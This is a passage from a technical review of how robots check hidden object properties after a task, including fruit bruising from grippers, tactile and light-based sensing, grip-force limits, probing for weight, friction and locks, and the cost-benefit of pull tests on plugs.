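Patel, Vazquez Pantoja and colleagues (2025) inspected the same fruit twice in *ANGEL*. Their gripper closes two soft plastic pockets around a tomato like a drawstring bag. A person held the gripper up to the plant and pulled, while a motor controlled the grip. None of the 56 tomatoes had visible damage when picked. Five days later, two of the 23 medium tomatoes (8.6%) and three of the 33 small ones (9.0%) had a dent, a flattened patch or a collapsed spot, usually a few millimetres long. A visual completion check on harvest day would have accepted all 56, including the five that later showed bruises.

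With two bruises in 23 tomatoes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 28%. For all 56 together, the range is 3% to 20%. The trial had no hand-picked tomatoes for comparison, so some of the bruises may have formed on the plant or in storage. In the apple trial, a few of the apples that no machine had touched were bruised too. To show that a gripper bruises fewer than 1% of tomatoes, a team would need to pick about 300 and find no bruises.

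Patel and colleagues also pressed 24 other tomatoes until they burst or showed a permanent bruise. The average force this took was well above the force needed to pull a tomato from the plant, yet five of the picked tomatoes bruised. One likely reason is that the breaking force was recorded at visible damage, after the first cells had ruptured. Another is that the weakest fruit break at less than the average force. The sensor also measured the upward pull on the tomato, not the squeeze around it.

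### Looking under the skin

A robot sorting fruit can't wait five days. Beveridge and Nayar (2026), in *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?*, looked for bruises immediately after a grasp by projecting a fine pattern of light and dark squares onto an apple. Some light bounces straight off the skin. The rest enters the flesh, scatters and comes out somewhere else, so it reaches the dark squares too. If half the squares are lit, a point on the apple has brightness

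B = direct + ½ scattered

when its square is lit, and

K = ½ scattered

when its square is dark. Shifting the pattern gives both values for every point, and the scattered light is then 2K. Patchy scattering indicates uneven water content under the skin, which often accompanies bruising.

Their pictures show uneven patches under the skin of two apples, one gripped with a fixed force of 3 newtons per finger and the other with a force chosen for an average apple. A third apple, gripped by their method, which adjusts the force during the grasp, had none. They offer these pictures as illustrations, without counts or error rates.

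The patches may not have been bruises. The robot's fingertips were soft gel pads, which spread the load. By Hertz's formula for elastic contact, which Beveridge and Nayar use in their own model, a force of 3 newtons through such a pad onto an apple 8 cm across spreads over about 1.4 square centimetres, with a peak pressure near 33 kilopascals. Flesh in the kiwifruit model above yields at 491 kilopascals, about fifteen times that pressure. Apple flesh may yield at a different pressure, and a thin pad spreads the load less well than the formula assumes, but the gap is large. The squeeze may have moved water within the flesh without rupturing cells. Cutting the apples open a few days later would have helped to settle the question.

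Other evidence for the general approach is better. *Enhancing Apple's Defect Classification* (2024) cites work in which combining patterned light with images at several wavelengths revealed defects on and beneath the skin of two apple varieties. Infrared light is particularly useful because damaged flesh reflects it differently from sound flesh.

X-rays reach deeper into the fruit. *Joint 2D to 3D image registration workflow for comparing multiple slice photographs* (2023) compares CT scans of 107 stored apples with photographs of the same apples after slicing. Dark regions in the scans matched brown flesh, and the scans revealed brown patches in some apples that had been judged healthy after slicing. The browning came from storage disorders, not handling. A CT scanner is impractical on a picking robot, but it could provide a reference for testing a quicker method such as patterned light.

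### Feeling for soft and hard spots

A gripper already touches the fruit, so it can check for the soft spot that a bruise leaves. In *Efficient Force and Stiffness Prediction in Robotic Produce Handling*, Fairchild, Chen and Tan (2025) covered a robot's fingers with a cheap material whose electrical resistance falls under pressure. When the fingers close to a fixed width, a firm apple pushes back harder than a soft one, so the resistance falls further.

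They measured one apple, dropped it on a cement floor and measured it again, with ten trials. Before the drop, the resistance fell by an average of 24.9%. Afterwards it fell by 15.8%, and by 5.9% at the sensor pads that touched the bruise. The readings take more than 15 seconds to settle, so the researchers fitted a curve to the first 2.5 seconds and predicted the final value. In separate tests on silicone sheets, this reduced the error at 2.5 seconds from 9.2% to 2.5%.

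The signal was clear, but the researchers knew where the bruise was and had earlier readings from the same apple for comparison. A robot that picks up an unfamiliar apple has no earlier reading, and a soft reading might mean that the apple is ripe. Comparing several spots on the apple would help, since ripening softens the whole fruit and a bruise softens one side. However, the robot would have to regrip the apple several times, and each squeeze might cause a new bruise.

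Shami and colleagues used a camera to check for lasting deformation instead. Their robot measured a date, moved it, released it and measured it again. A purely elastic fruit would return to its original size. Ajwa dates had changed by 0.8 mm, Barhi by 0.6 mm and Sagai by 0.4 mm. Shami and colleagues conclude that the dates had stayed within their elastic range, because the changes were under 1 mm and no bruises were visible.

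The measurements don't support that conclusion. On a date 2.5 cm wide, 0.8 mm is about 3%, and any lasting change suggests that the fruit did not fully spring back. The dates may have been recovering slowly, or the camera may have been slightly off. Repeating the measurement an hour later, and on unsqueezed dates, would distinguish these explanations from real damage.

Touch can also find defects that existed before the robot handled the object. *Woody breast* is a muscle disorder of fast-growing chickens in which fibrous tissue builds up and parts of the breast harden. Mild cases can look normal but have small hard spots inside. Pallerla, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TACTUS*, built a robotic tool that takes about 30 seconds to press on a fillet with 20 motorised probes. A depth camera first measures the fillet's thickness under each probe, which then compresses the meat by 20% of that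 thickness. Without this adjustment, a thick fillet could seem harder than a thin one.

The researchers tested 100 fillets that a specialist had sorted by hand. The average force was 5.3 newtons for normal fillets, 5.2 for mild cases, 6.9 for moderate ones and 6.7 for severe ones. On average, the tool could therefore separate normal and mild fillets from moderate and severe ones, but it could not detect mild cases or rank the worse ones. Single readings overlap heavily. If they follow a bell curve, a reading from a moderate or severe fillet exceeds one from a normal or mild fillet only about 63% of the time. The robot took about 14 readings per fillet, and the differences were much larger at the head end of the breast, so combining readings from there should work better.

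The tool's readings correlated only moderately (0.44) with those from a standard laboratory instrument. Part of the disagreement reflects real differences in hardness, because the two instruments pressed different spots and hardness varies across a fillet. The probes were also imprecise. Their estimates of peak force in calibration were off by 3.3 newtons on average, twice the difference between the milder and the worse fillets.

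### Limiting the squeeze

A robot can also try to avoid bruising fruit by limiting how hard it grips. No single force suits every fruit. Shuto and Vasconcellos Vargas (2026) note in *Sensorless strain-bounded grasping of fruit* that a whole tomato's stiffness falls from about 10,000 newtons per metre when firm to about 2,000 when overripe, so a force that holds a heavy tomato can crush a soft one. Three recent systems choose the force in different ways.

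Shami and colleagues' model predicts the stress at which a date yields, using its size measured by a camera, its variety, and whether it is dry, normal or moist. They trained it on about 500 dates squeezed in a laboratory. For combinations of variety and moisture absent from training, it explained about 70% of the variation in yield stress. The robot gripped Sagai dates with 0.30 newtons, Barhi with 0.60 and Ajwa with 1.25, and dropped none. The robot can set its force before it touches the fruit, but two dates of the same size, variety and moisture get the same force, even if one has a soft side. Even a prediction that is right on average is too high for about half of the fruit, so the robot needs to grip well below the predicted limit.

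Beveridge and Nayar refine their estimate during the grasp. The robot identifies the kind of fruit and starts from typical properties, which they measured on 270 fruits and vegetables of 52 kinds. Touch sensors then show how far the surface gives as the fingers close, which indicates its stiffness, and lifting adds information about mass and friction. From these the robot calculates the smallest grip force F that satisfies

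μF + τA ≥ mg,

where mg is the fruit's weight, μ is the coefficient of friction and A is the contact area. The shear strength τ measures how strongly each unit of that area resists sliding. A soft fruit flattens against the fingers and increases A, so it needs less force than a hard fruit of the same weight.

They compared this with simpler rules in 5,000 simulated grasps. Excess force is the amount above the minimum needed, per finger.

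| How the robot sets the force | Average excess force | Successful lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 newtons | 2.07 N | 100% |
| Average properties for this kind of fruit | 0.22 N | 89% |
| Properties estimated during the grasp | 0.21 N | 95% |
| Same, with a safety margin | 0.61 N | 99% |

Adapting the grip to each fruit was hardly gentler than using the average for its kind. The robot dropped fruit less often, but even that difference is within the study's margins of error. The robot never estimates the force at which a fruit would bruise. The study uses excess force as a proxy for damage, and the method assumes that the lightest grip that holds a fruit won't damage it. It also assumes that the fruit is equally firm all over, which is untrue of a fruit that is already bruised.

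Shuto and Vasconcellos Vargas limit the fruit's compression instead, and need no touch or force sensor. If a fruit of size D and stiffness k is squeezed with force F, it shortens by the fraction F/(kD), called the strain. To keep the strain below a chosen limit ε, the gripper should stop at

F = εkD.

The gap between the fingers at first contact gives D. The stiffness k is harder to measure because the robot has to press the fruit. It therefore starts by assuming the k of the softest fruit it is likely to handle, and presses only as far as would be safe for that fruit. The motor's effort and the finger's movement then give a better estimate of k, kept deliberately low, which allows a slightly harder press. After up to eight such steps, the gripper holds its position and lifts.

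In simulation, the controller carried 92% of objects and damaged 0.3%, while a fixed force of 5 newtons carried 94% and damaged 65%. "Damage" here meant a strain above 1.5%, so the result mainly shows that the controller keeps to its limit. The researchers then tested real tomatoes on the SO-101 arm. In each setting, the arm gripped five cherry tomatoes and three medium ones, twice each.

| Setting | Cherry: carried | Cherry: marked | Medium: carried | Medium: marked |
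|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at first contact | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Fixed 10 newtons | 10 of 10 | 8 | 5 of 6 | 3 |
| Strain limit of 3% | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Strain limit of 12% | 10 of 10 | 1 | 6 of 6 | 3 |

The 12% strain limit was the only setting that carried everything, and it adapted its force well, typically applying 3.8 newtons to cherry tomatoes and 12.2 to medium ones. But for cherry tomatoes alone, stopping at first contact worked just as well and left no marks. On medium tomatoes, the strain limit marked as many as the fixed force did. It also gripped them harder than necessary, since Shuto and Vasconcellos Vargas estimate that carrying the heaviest takes about 8 newtons. The controller presses up to its limit even when less force would hold the fruit. Combining it with an estimate of the minimum force, as in Beveridge and Nayar's method, would let a robot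 stop sooner.

An operator who didn't know the setting scored each tomato for marks when the robot released it. One tomato looked unchanged but counted as marked because it felt soft. Nobody checked the tomatoes again days later, so the scores could leave out bruises that took days to appear, like those on five of Patel and colleagues' tomatoes.

The strain limit also depends on correctly guessing how soft the softest fruit will be. When the simulated objects were softer than the assumed minimum, the controller damaged all 100 of them because its first press already exceeded the limit. Overripe tomatoes are the most likely to fall below that minimum and the easiest to bruise. An operator could set the minimum lower, but the robot would then start with a weaker grip and might drop heavy fruit if later measurements failed to raise its estimate of the fruit's stiffness.

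None of these limits covers damage outside the grip. Apples in the harvesting trial could also hit a branch, land badly on the foam or knock together on the conveyor, so they could bruise even if the robot squeezed each one perfectly.

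## Mass, friction and hidden catches: acting in order to find out

A robot has to lift, push or pull an object to work out its weight or friction, or to find a hidden catch. It infers these properties from what happens, because it can't detect them just by looking.

### Weighing three identical cubes

*IMBench* (Maurya, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated robot arm three cubes that look the same but weigh 50, 100 and 200 g. The robot must place them in three marked zones, from lightest to heaviest. The attempt ends in failure if any cube goes in the wrong zone, so the robot can't sort them by trial and error. It has to lift a cube, hold it still and read the force at its wrist, which is higher than with an empty hand by about 0.5, 1 or 2 newtons, depending on the cube.

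Five VLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90 to 100% on both recognising that the task needs a trial lift and writing a workable plan. But no robot completed the task. GPT-5.5 scored zero when it controlled the arm one movement at a time, even though it received the force readings. Giving it the exact position of every object didn't help. Three trained policies also failed all 100 of their attempts.

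These zeros are weak evidence about whether the models can compare weights. The trained policies had no force or touch readings, but a robot that placed the cubes competently could still guess their order correctly one time in six, so the policies must also have failed at handling the cubes. GPT-5.5 also scored zero on 12 of the other 15 tasks it attempted. GPT-6 Astra, which used wrist-force readings to insert real connectors in Contact Harness, might do better.

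In *Chain of Interaction Benchmark (COIN)*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap between understanding and movement. In their 50 simulated tasks, a robot must act before it has all the information it needs, for example by opening several doors and drawers to find an apple. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

### Shaking a closed capsule

Lifting a container reveals its weight but not its contents. In an early study, *Deep Neural Object Analysis by Interactive Auditory Exploration with a Humanoid Robot* (2018), Eppe, Kerzel and colleagues had a child-sized robot shake plastic capsules beside its ear, where a microphone recorded the rattle. The 30 capsules looked alike and held ten materials, such as rice, sand and coins, in three amounts each.

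From about 0.6 seconds of sound, a neural network identified the material correctly 91% of the time. It always recognised rice but got sugar right only 69% of the time, and when it was wrong it usually mistook the sugar for sand. A second network estimated the weight with an average error of 3.5 g, compared with 9.4 g for always guessing the average weight. An error of 3.5 g is large for capsules averaging 13 g, so a robot would do better to weigh them and use the sound to identify the material. The test recordings came from the same 30 capsules as the training recordings, so the results don't show how well the method works on a new container.

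### Learning from a failed attempt

A robot can learn about an object's hidden properties from the outcome of an attempt at the task. If a door jams when pushed, for example, it probably has to be pulled. Ko, Chan and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* to a robot that plans by generating a short video of the task going well and then moves its arm to match.

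When a plan fails, the system compares a video of the failure with stored recordings of earlier attempts, both successful and failed. It picks a similar recording and looks up a successful attempt made under the same hidden conditions as that recording. It uses a list of numbers computed from the successful attempt as its first description of how the object behaves. It then adjusts these numbers so that a video model using them reproduces the failure as closely as possible. It generates two new plans and chooses the one that looks less like the plans that have already failed.

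Ko and colleagues tested this on four real tasks, with 18 to 25 training videos for each. The table shows how often the robot succeeded on the attempt after a failure, both with this method and with a version that made a new plan without using the failure.

| Task | Hidden property | Failure ignored | Failure used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | Whether to push or pull | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Slide a block to a line | Friction | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
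| Balance a bar on a pivot | Centre of mass | 7 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Launch a ball to a set height | Mass of the ball | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Overall success rose from 30% to 64%. The gains for the door and the block could be due to chance, but those for the bar and the ball probably aren't. A bar that tips to the left shows which way to move it, and a ball that falls short shows that it needs a different launch. The recordings mattered for the ball because the lightest one needed the hardest launch, which Ko and colleagues attribute to air resistance. A robot that assumed heavier balls always need more force would have adjusted the wrong way.

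The door result is less impressive than it looks. There are only two options, so one failure should reveal the correct one, yet the robot failed again in six of 20 trials. It may have repeated the wrong motion or carried out the right one badly.

In simulation, the researchers also measured how much the attempt revealed about a bar's centre of mass. Predictions from an image taken before the robot touched the bar were no better than guessing the average. The same kind of prediction from video of the robot pushing the bar explained 77% of the variation.

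The system never acts just to gain information, and it can use only what a camera shows. A tipping bar is easy to see, but a stuck drawer looks the same whatever is holding it.

### Pushing a part to learn how it moves

*Open-World Law-to-Action* (Mabrok, 2026) describes a robot that probes deliberately. It works in unfamiliar simulated kitchens and receives instructions such as "open the drawer halfway, gently".

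A VLM, Claude Opus 5.5, first lists the movable parts in a picture. For each part, it suggests the direction and range of motion, what forces may act on it (such as a closing spring) and what may be locking it. The robot treats these suggestions as starting probabilities. It never puts the chance that any force is present below 5% or above 95%, so measurements can still overturn a wrong suggestion.

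The robot then pushes the part and records the force and the movement. For a part that moves in one way, it fits the equation

m q̈ = u − b q̇ − F sgn(q̇) − Σ αⱼ fⱼ(q, q̇),

where q is how far the part has moved, q̇ its speed and q̈ its acceleration. The robot pushes with force u against the part's inertia m, a drag b that grows with speed, and a constant friction F that always opposes the motion. Each fⱼ is the known form of some other force, such as a spring that pulls harder as q increases, and αⱼ is its unknown strength. The equation is linear in the unknowns, so ordinary regression can estimate them. The robot adds a spring to its description only if the spring improves the fit enough to justify the extra term.

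A robot may have to move an object in both directions to distinguish its weight from friction. Suppose a drawer has to be lifted over a catch before it slides, and the lifted part weighs 10 newtons and has 3 newtons of friction. Raising it takes 13 newtons. Lowering it slowly takes an upward force of only 7 newtons, because friction now helps hold it up. A robot that has only raised the drawer can't tell how much of the 13 newtons is friction. If it assumes all of it is, it will push down with 13 newtons when it should be holding up with 7, and the drawer will drop. Moving the drawer briefly in both directions lets the robot calculate both. The weight is half the sum of the two forces, (13 + 7)/2 = 10, and the friction is half the difference, (13 − 7)/2 = 3.

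Once the robot has measured how the part moves, it can interpret the instruction. "Halfway" means between 40% and 60% of the distance to the stop, wherever the stop turns out to be. "Gently" limits the speed, including the speed at which the part hits the stop. "One click" on a knob means the next position where the knob will stay by itself. If the clicks have strength A and spacing p, and a return spring has stiffness k, such positions can exist only when

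2πA/p > k.

With a stronger spring, the knob always turns back to zero. The instruction is then impossible, although the knob looks no different.

Mabrok counts a correct report that a task is impossible as a success. A task may be impossible because the part is jammed, or because the only thing that unlocks it is something the instruction forbids the robot to touch. A robot that kept pulling could break the part, but if only completed movements counted, stopping would never improve its score. The robot can't score well by reporting every task as impossible, because only 15 of the 117 tasks in the test kitchens were impossible.

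The robot succeeded in 94 of those 117 tasks, completing 81 of the 102 possible ones and refusing 13 of the 15 impossible ones. With a full list of the movable parts, it succeeded in 115. Most of the difference came from parts that the VLM had missed, often the part that released a lock.

In a simpler test with valves it already knew about, the robot succeeded in 98% of attempts when it could probe and 61% when it couldn't. It usually probed before turning a valve halfway, because it first had to find the stop, but it didn't probe before turning one fully, since that would take the valve to the stop anyway.

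### Jammed, or locked by something unseen?

If a drawer won't open, it may be jammed, or it may have a catch that the VLM didn't list. The robot can't tell which by pulling, because the drawer stays shut in both cases. Mabrok proves that no number of pulls changes the relative probability of the two cases as long as the robot leaves the unlisted catch alone, so the robot has to look again.

In one set of scenes, the VLM described 27 drawers as simply sliding, but each had to be lifted first. The robot pulled each drawer, found it locked, and sent the VLM a closer picture with a list of the motions that had failed. The VLM then found the lifting motion in all 27 cases. Across all the tasks in these scenes, second looks like these raised successes from 284 to 329 of 366. In the other 37 tasks, the robot reached the goal but broke a safety rule by lowering a part before measuring its weight.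 Having the robot first measure the force in both directions raised successes on a new set of scenes from 297 to 313 of 363.

These tests applied the robot's force directly to the part. When Mabrok simulated the whole arm in other scenes, the robot succeeded at 247 of 366 tasks, compared with 354 without the arm. Early versions also reported free doors as jammed when the grip had slipped, a mistake that can also happen in a pull test on a plug. The robot now treats a failed pull as evidence of a lock only to the extent that its wrist sensor shows the force reaching the part. Mabrok has not yet tested the method on real hinges and drawers.

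### Remembering what the robot felt

A robot may also need to remember the result of a probe, because after it weighs one of the three cubes and puts it down, the cube still looks like the others.

*FM-VLA* (Li, Li et al., 2026) studied this problem with a real two-armed robot that had to press a button exactly one, two or three times. The button barely moves and then springs back, so the scene looks the same after one press as after two. The force at the wrist also returns to its earlier level. A policy that uses only its current readings therefore can't determine how many presses remain.

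The system records wrist forces from the start of the task. A network compresses this record into eight short lists of numbers. It learned to do this by reconstructing the original forces from the compressed version. The VLA receives these lists along with the current images and the last second of joint positions. The table compares this force memory with other kinds of memory, over 18 trials per task.

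| What the robot remembers | Find a block under one of two cups | Press a button N times | Wipe a bowl N times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Last 0.9 seconds of force | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Earlier images | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| Recent joint positions | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| All forces | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| All forces and recent joint positions | 18 | 13 | 14 |

The robot needed both the full force record and the recent joint positions to count presses and wipes. Without the joint positions, its arm moved erratically before making contact. The cup task is weaker evidence that remembering force matters, because the robot found the block every time with joint positions alone.

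The comparison with images may also be a little unfair, because the version that remembered images stored five frames taken 1.5 seconds apart, and a quick press could fall between two of them. More frequent images might help but would slow the robot down. Even with five frames, this version took 100 milliseconds to compute each set of movements, compared with 64 for the version that remembered forces.

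### What a probe can disturb

Probing can itself make a robot fail its task. In another IMBench task, the robot must find a red cube hidden under one of three lids. The best policy succeeded in half its attempts, and its most common mistake was pushing so hard that the lids and cubes fell off the table.

Mabrok's robot reduces this risk by pushing a closed part only slightly harder than friction is likely to require, so the door doesn't fly open if a catch suddenly gives way. The robot also slows down wherever there might be a stop. A version that relied on its best estimate without allowing for uncertainty broke a safety rule in 20% of the valve tests, mostly by hitting the stop too fast.

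Some probes are safe only with certain contents. Shaking a box is harmless if it holds rice but may break eggs, and lifting an open cup to weigh it can spill the drink. Learning from failure can also cause damage. Ko and colleagues could put a fallen bar back on the table and try again, but a robot that learns a tray's centre of mass by dropping it breaks the glasses on the tray.

A probe can also make the robot's records wrong. In one of Mabrok's tests, cabinet doors swung shut when the robot let go after failing to open them. The robot's record still listed them as open, so it reached for the handle in the wrong place 13 times. It handled only 34 of 50 requests to close something correctly, either by closing the part or by reporting that it was already shut. Mabrok then had the robot look again at any part it had already moved, and it handled all 50 requests correctly in new scenes.

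## What the cases share, where they differ, and how to choose a test

Some properties change after the robot has finished. A cabinet door may swing shut after the robot lets go, tea cools in its cup, a roast keeps cooking on the plate, and a bruise darkens over several days. A completion check therefore has to measure the right property at the right time, preferably without damaging the object. The table compares the seven cases on these points.

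| Case | What is hidden | Does it change after the robot stops? | Best direct measurement | Usual proxy signals | Does testing harm the object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill level | Height of the liquid in an opaque cup | Hardly, once drips and foam settle | Radar from above an open cup | Pitch of the pour, the bottle's loss of weight | No |
| Latch engagement | Whether the latch has closed and will hold | Not unless something moves the plug | Pull with a measured force | Insertion depth, a click | Rarely, if the force is well chosen |
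| Temperature | Temperature of the contents | Yes, it drifts towards room temperature | Thermometer in the contents | Surface temperature | No, if the thermometer is clean |
| Doneness | How hot the coldest part became, and for how long | Yes, the middle keeps heating for a while | Thermometer probe at the coldest point | Browning, elapsed time | Slightly, through a hole and lost juice |
| Cleanliness | Residue and living microbes | Yes, microbes can multiply or return | Culture of a swab, for microbes | Visible stains, the record of the wipe | No, but a culture takes a day or more |
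| Internal damage | Ruptured cells under the skin | Yes, bruises turn brown and can spread | Cutting the fruit open | Grip force, softness | Cutting destroys it, and squeezing can bruise it |
| Mass, friction and hidden catches | Weight, resistance to motion, or a lock | Usually not | Lifting or pushing with a force sensor | Size and appearance | Usually not, but it can spill or break the contents |

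A check on a latch or a fill level stays valid until somebody disturbs the object, while a temperature reading on a cup of tea is out of date within minutes. Bruising is harder to check, because the clearest evidence appears days after the robot has to report the result.

Many of the proxies describe what the robot did, such as how deep it pushed the plug, how long it heated the pan, where it moved the cloth or how hard it squeezed. The robot records these anyway, so using them takes almost no extra work. They work until the relation between the proxy and the property changes, and then they can fail without warning, as with meat that has already browned in the fridge.

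Cleanliness and bruising are the hardest cases because the direct test is either too slow or destructive. An operator can cut open a few apples from each crate, or culture a worktop once a week, but this only shows how often the process fails, without identifying every object that failed. The failure rate helps the operator decide whether a quicker test is worth running on every object.

### Naming the state

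A keypoint target constrains only positions, so a condition on a hidden property has to be specified another way. The goal can specify a state ("the chicken is cooked"), a threshold on a measurement ("the lowest reading in the middle is at least 73.9 °C"), a test the object must pass ("the plug stays in when pulled with 12 newtons") or a limit on what the robot may do ("never compress the tomato by more than 3%").

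Named states work well in simulation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BEHAVIOR-1K*, define 1,000 household activities in this way, with goals such as food being cooked and on top of a plate. Their simulator stores one temperature for each object and raises it when the object is near a heat source that is switched on. It also stores the highest temperature the object has reached, T(max). The object counts as cooked if

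T(cooked) ≤ T(max) < T(burnt),

where T(cooked) depends on the kind of food. By default, an object is frozen if its current temperature is below 0 °C and heated if it is above 75 °C. A container is filled when liquid takes up more than half its volume, and a surface is covered in a substance when it has at least 50 particles on it.

These definitions make hidden properties as easy to check as positions, partly by simplifying those properties. With one temperature per object, a simulated chicken can't be brown outside and raw in the middle. It also counts as cooked after an instant above the limit, although killing bacteria takes time. A table with 49 particles of dirt does not count as covered with dirt. The simulator joins two parts of an assembly when marked points on them come close enough, so position determines whether they are connected, and a plug cannot be in place but unlatched.

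Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use similar checks in RobotWorld, a set of 84 simulated tasks for AI agents. The checking program reads the simulator's state to determine, for instance, whether food is frozen or an appliance is on. The agent doesn't have access to that information and has to work from camera images, feedback from its movements and whatever robot readings the task allows. With one attempt at each task, GPT-6 Astra completed 16 of the 84, the most of the five models tested. Some attempts failed because the agent wrongly concluded that the task was complete and stopped.

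In a real kitchen, neither the robot nor the checking program has a stored state to read, so the robot has to put a sensor in the chicken or infer its temperature from something else. Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they trained Capek 0.5, a VLM for robot perception and reasoning, to verify states. They used BEHAVIOR-1K's stored states to help label the training examples, but gave the model only the instruction and the images up to that moment. They filtered out states that the images didn't support, which left states such as an open drawer or a switched-on appliance. The simulator could have supplied correct labels for invisible states too, but the model would have had nothing in the images to connect them with.

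A named state is still a good way to say what the user wants, but somebody has to translate it into a threshold or a test before a real robot can check it.

### Turning a phrase into a measurement

A threshold is easy to state for a property with a unit, such as temperature. It is harder for an instruction such as "hold it lightly", which depends on the object and the stage of the task. Wu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch*, built a verifier that scores touch readings against phrases like this. Their robot has a soft fingertip pad with a camera behind it that films how the pad deforms. One network turns the touch image into a list of numbers z, and another turns the phrase into a list e of the same length. The score is

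R = ⟨z, e⟩/(‖z‖‖e‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The networks' earlier training placed touches close to the phrases that describe them, so the researchers didn't have to write a separate rule for each task.

The robot uses the touch score before it moves. It generates ten candidate motions, and a learned model predicts how each would look and feel. A visual verifier picks the motion that makes the most progress on the task, and the robot then adjusts that motion's first steps to raise the touch score. A VLM has already divided the task into phases with different contact goals. When the robot transfers liquid with a pipette, for example, it should hold the bulb lightly on the way and squeeze only over the right cup.

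Wu and colleagues tested the verifier on pairs of attempts that people had rated differently. Its scores agreed with people's ranking for 78% of pairs when it used real touch readings and 82% when it used predicted ones, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance. On three real tasks (wiping marks, inserting a peg and using the pipette), the whole system raised overall success by 51% over the unaided policy and by at least 33% over steering with only vision or only touch. Adding the visual and touch scores together worked less well, because the visual score could dominate and the robot could then choose a motion that looked right but made poor contact.

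The verifier ranks attempts but doesn't determine whether any of them is good enough. A score of 0.6 for "grasp lightly" has no fixed meaning. To use the score as a completion check, somebody would have to set a pass mark using labelled attempts. The study also doesn't test whether the score can distinguish a latched plug from a loose one.

### Tests and limits

A goal that requires the object to pass a test is often closer to what the user cares about. The owner of a network cable wants it to stay plugged in when somebody moves it, whatever the latch looks like. The goal should specify how much force the robot applies, in what direction and for how long. Duration also matters in RobotWorld, where a drone carrying a hanging load must keep it within set bounds for at least the last two seconds. The clock restarts if the load leaves the bounds, so a load that only swings through the right position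 doesn't pass.

Several tests can be combined. *VeriTouch* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this to filter artificial training data, which consists of generated videos of a robot at work with matching touch readings. The system rejects a recording if contact occurs at different times in the video and the touch readings, if the readings differ too much from those of real sensors, if a vision-language model judges the estimated force implausible for the task, or if the video contains visible physical errors.

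Filtering the artificial data raised success more than adding it did. Across four policies and five real tasks, average success was 19.4% with real demonstrations alone, 22.9% with unfiltered artificial data added, and 33.8% with filtered artificial data. Filtering by video alone gave lower success than filtering by both video and touch.

Limits on the robot's behaviour are most useful when no test at the end can show whether the task succeeded, as with a fresh bruise. The robot can check a limit from its own record of forces and movements. In a RobotWorld task that requires reverse parking within boundaries, a correct final position doesn't make up for crossing a boundary on the way. BEHAVIOR-1K marks an object as broken when a contact force exceeds its threshold, so staying under the limit guarantees that the object is intact. Staying under a limit doesn't guarantee that real fruit is undamaged,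 because the fruit may be softer than expected or already bruised.

Most tasks need more than one of these forms. A goal for cooked chicken might require that the breast is on the plate, that the lowest reading near its centre has reached 73.9 °C, and that the robot washed the thermometer probe before touching other food with it.

### What a test is worth

A robot should run a test only if the result is worth the time and possible harm. *Active Visual Perception* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of systems that choose what to observe next, argues that researchers should weigh an observation's benefit against its drawbacks and risks, and compare it with simpler strategies. A pull test on network plugs, with hypothetical numbers, can illustrate the calculation.

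Suppose that 90% of plugs are latched, and that the test passes 98% of latched plugs and 5% of loose ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a plug is latched after each result:

P(latched | pass) = (0.9 × 0.98)/(0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.882/0.887 ≈ 99.4%

P(latched | fail) = (0.9 × 0.02)/(0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.018/0.113 ≈ 16%.

The test rarely fails a latched plug, but there are nine times as many latched plugs as loose ones, so about one in six plugs that fail is actually latched.

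Now suppose a loose plug the robot misses takes 20 minutes of somebody's time, a retry takes 1 minute and always succeeds, and the test takes 0.3 minutes.

| Strategy | Calculation | Expected loss per plug |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every plug | 0.1 × 20 | 2 |
| Redo every plug | 1 | 1 |
| Test every plug and redo those that fail | 0.3 + 0.005 × 20 + 0.113 × 1 | about 0.51 |

Testing reduces the expected loss to about 0.51, compared with 2 for accepting every plug and 1 for redoing every plug. Excluding the test itself, the loss is 0.213, of which 0.1 comes from missed plugs and 0.113 from retries. Testing is therefore the best of the three options as long as the test adds less than about 0.79 (1 − 0.213) to the loss. If it adds between about 0.79 and 1.79, testing still beats accepting every plug, but redoing every plug is better.

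The assumption that retries always succeed favours redoing every plug. If a retry latches only nine times in ten, like the first attempt, redoing every plug once without testing has an expected loss of 1 + 2 = 3, which is worse than accepting them all. A robot that tests again after each retry, until the plug passes, has an expected loss of about 0.58. Testing is then worthwhile as long as each test adds less than about 1.56 to the loss.

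The best choice also depends on the failure rate. Under the original assumptions, with a test that costs 0.3, testing every plug costs least when between about 2% and 35% of plugs are loose. Accepting them all is cheaper when fewer are loose, and redoing them all is cheaper when more are. The robot needs an estimate of the failure rate to choose among these options, which is one reason to test a sample even when testing every object would be too expensive.

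Harm to the object adds to the expected loss. If the pull weakened one in 50 of the latched plugs that passed so much that they later failed, the expected loss would rise by about 0.35, to a total of 0.87. That would still be slightly less than the loss from redoing every plug.

### Repeating a measurement or adding a different one

A second pull may do little to reduce the remaining errors. A loose plug that passes the first pull probably does so because its electrical contacts grip tightly, and they will grip just as tightly the second time. If that explains every false acceptance, the second pull adds no confidence. If the two results were instead independent, a loose plug would pass both pulls only once in 400 times, and a second pass would raise confidence from 99.4% to 99.97%.

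The same problem affects averages. If each reading has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n readings has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the errors in repeated readings have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten readings still leaves 55% of the variance of a single reading, and no number of readings can reduce it below 50%. The errors in repeated thermal images of a shiny kettle are almost perfectly correlated, because the images all underestimate the temperature for the same reason.

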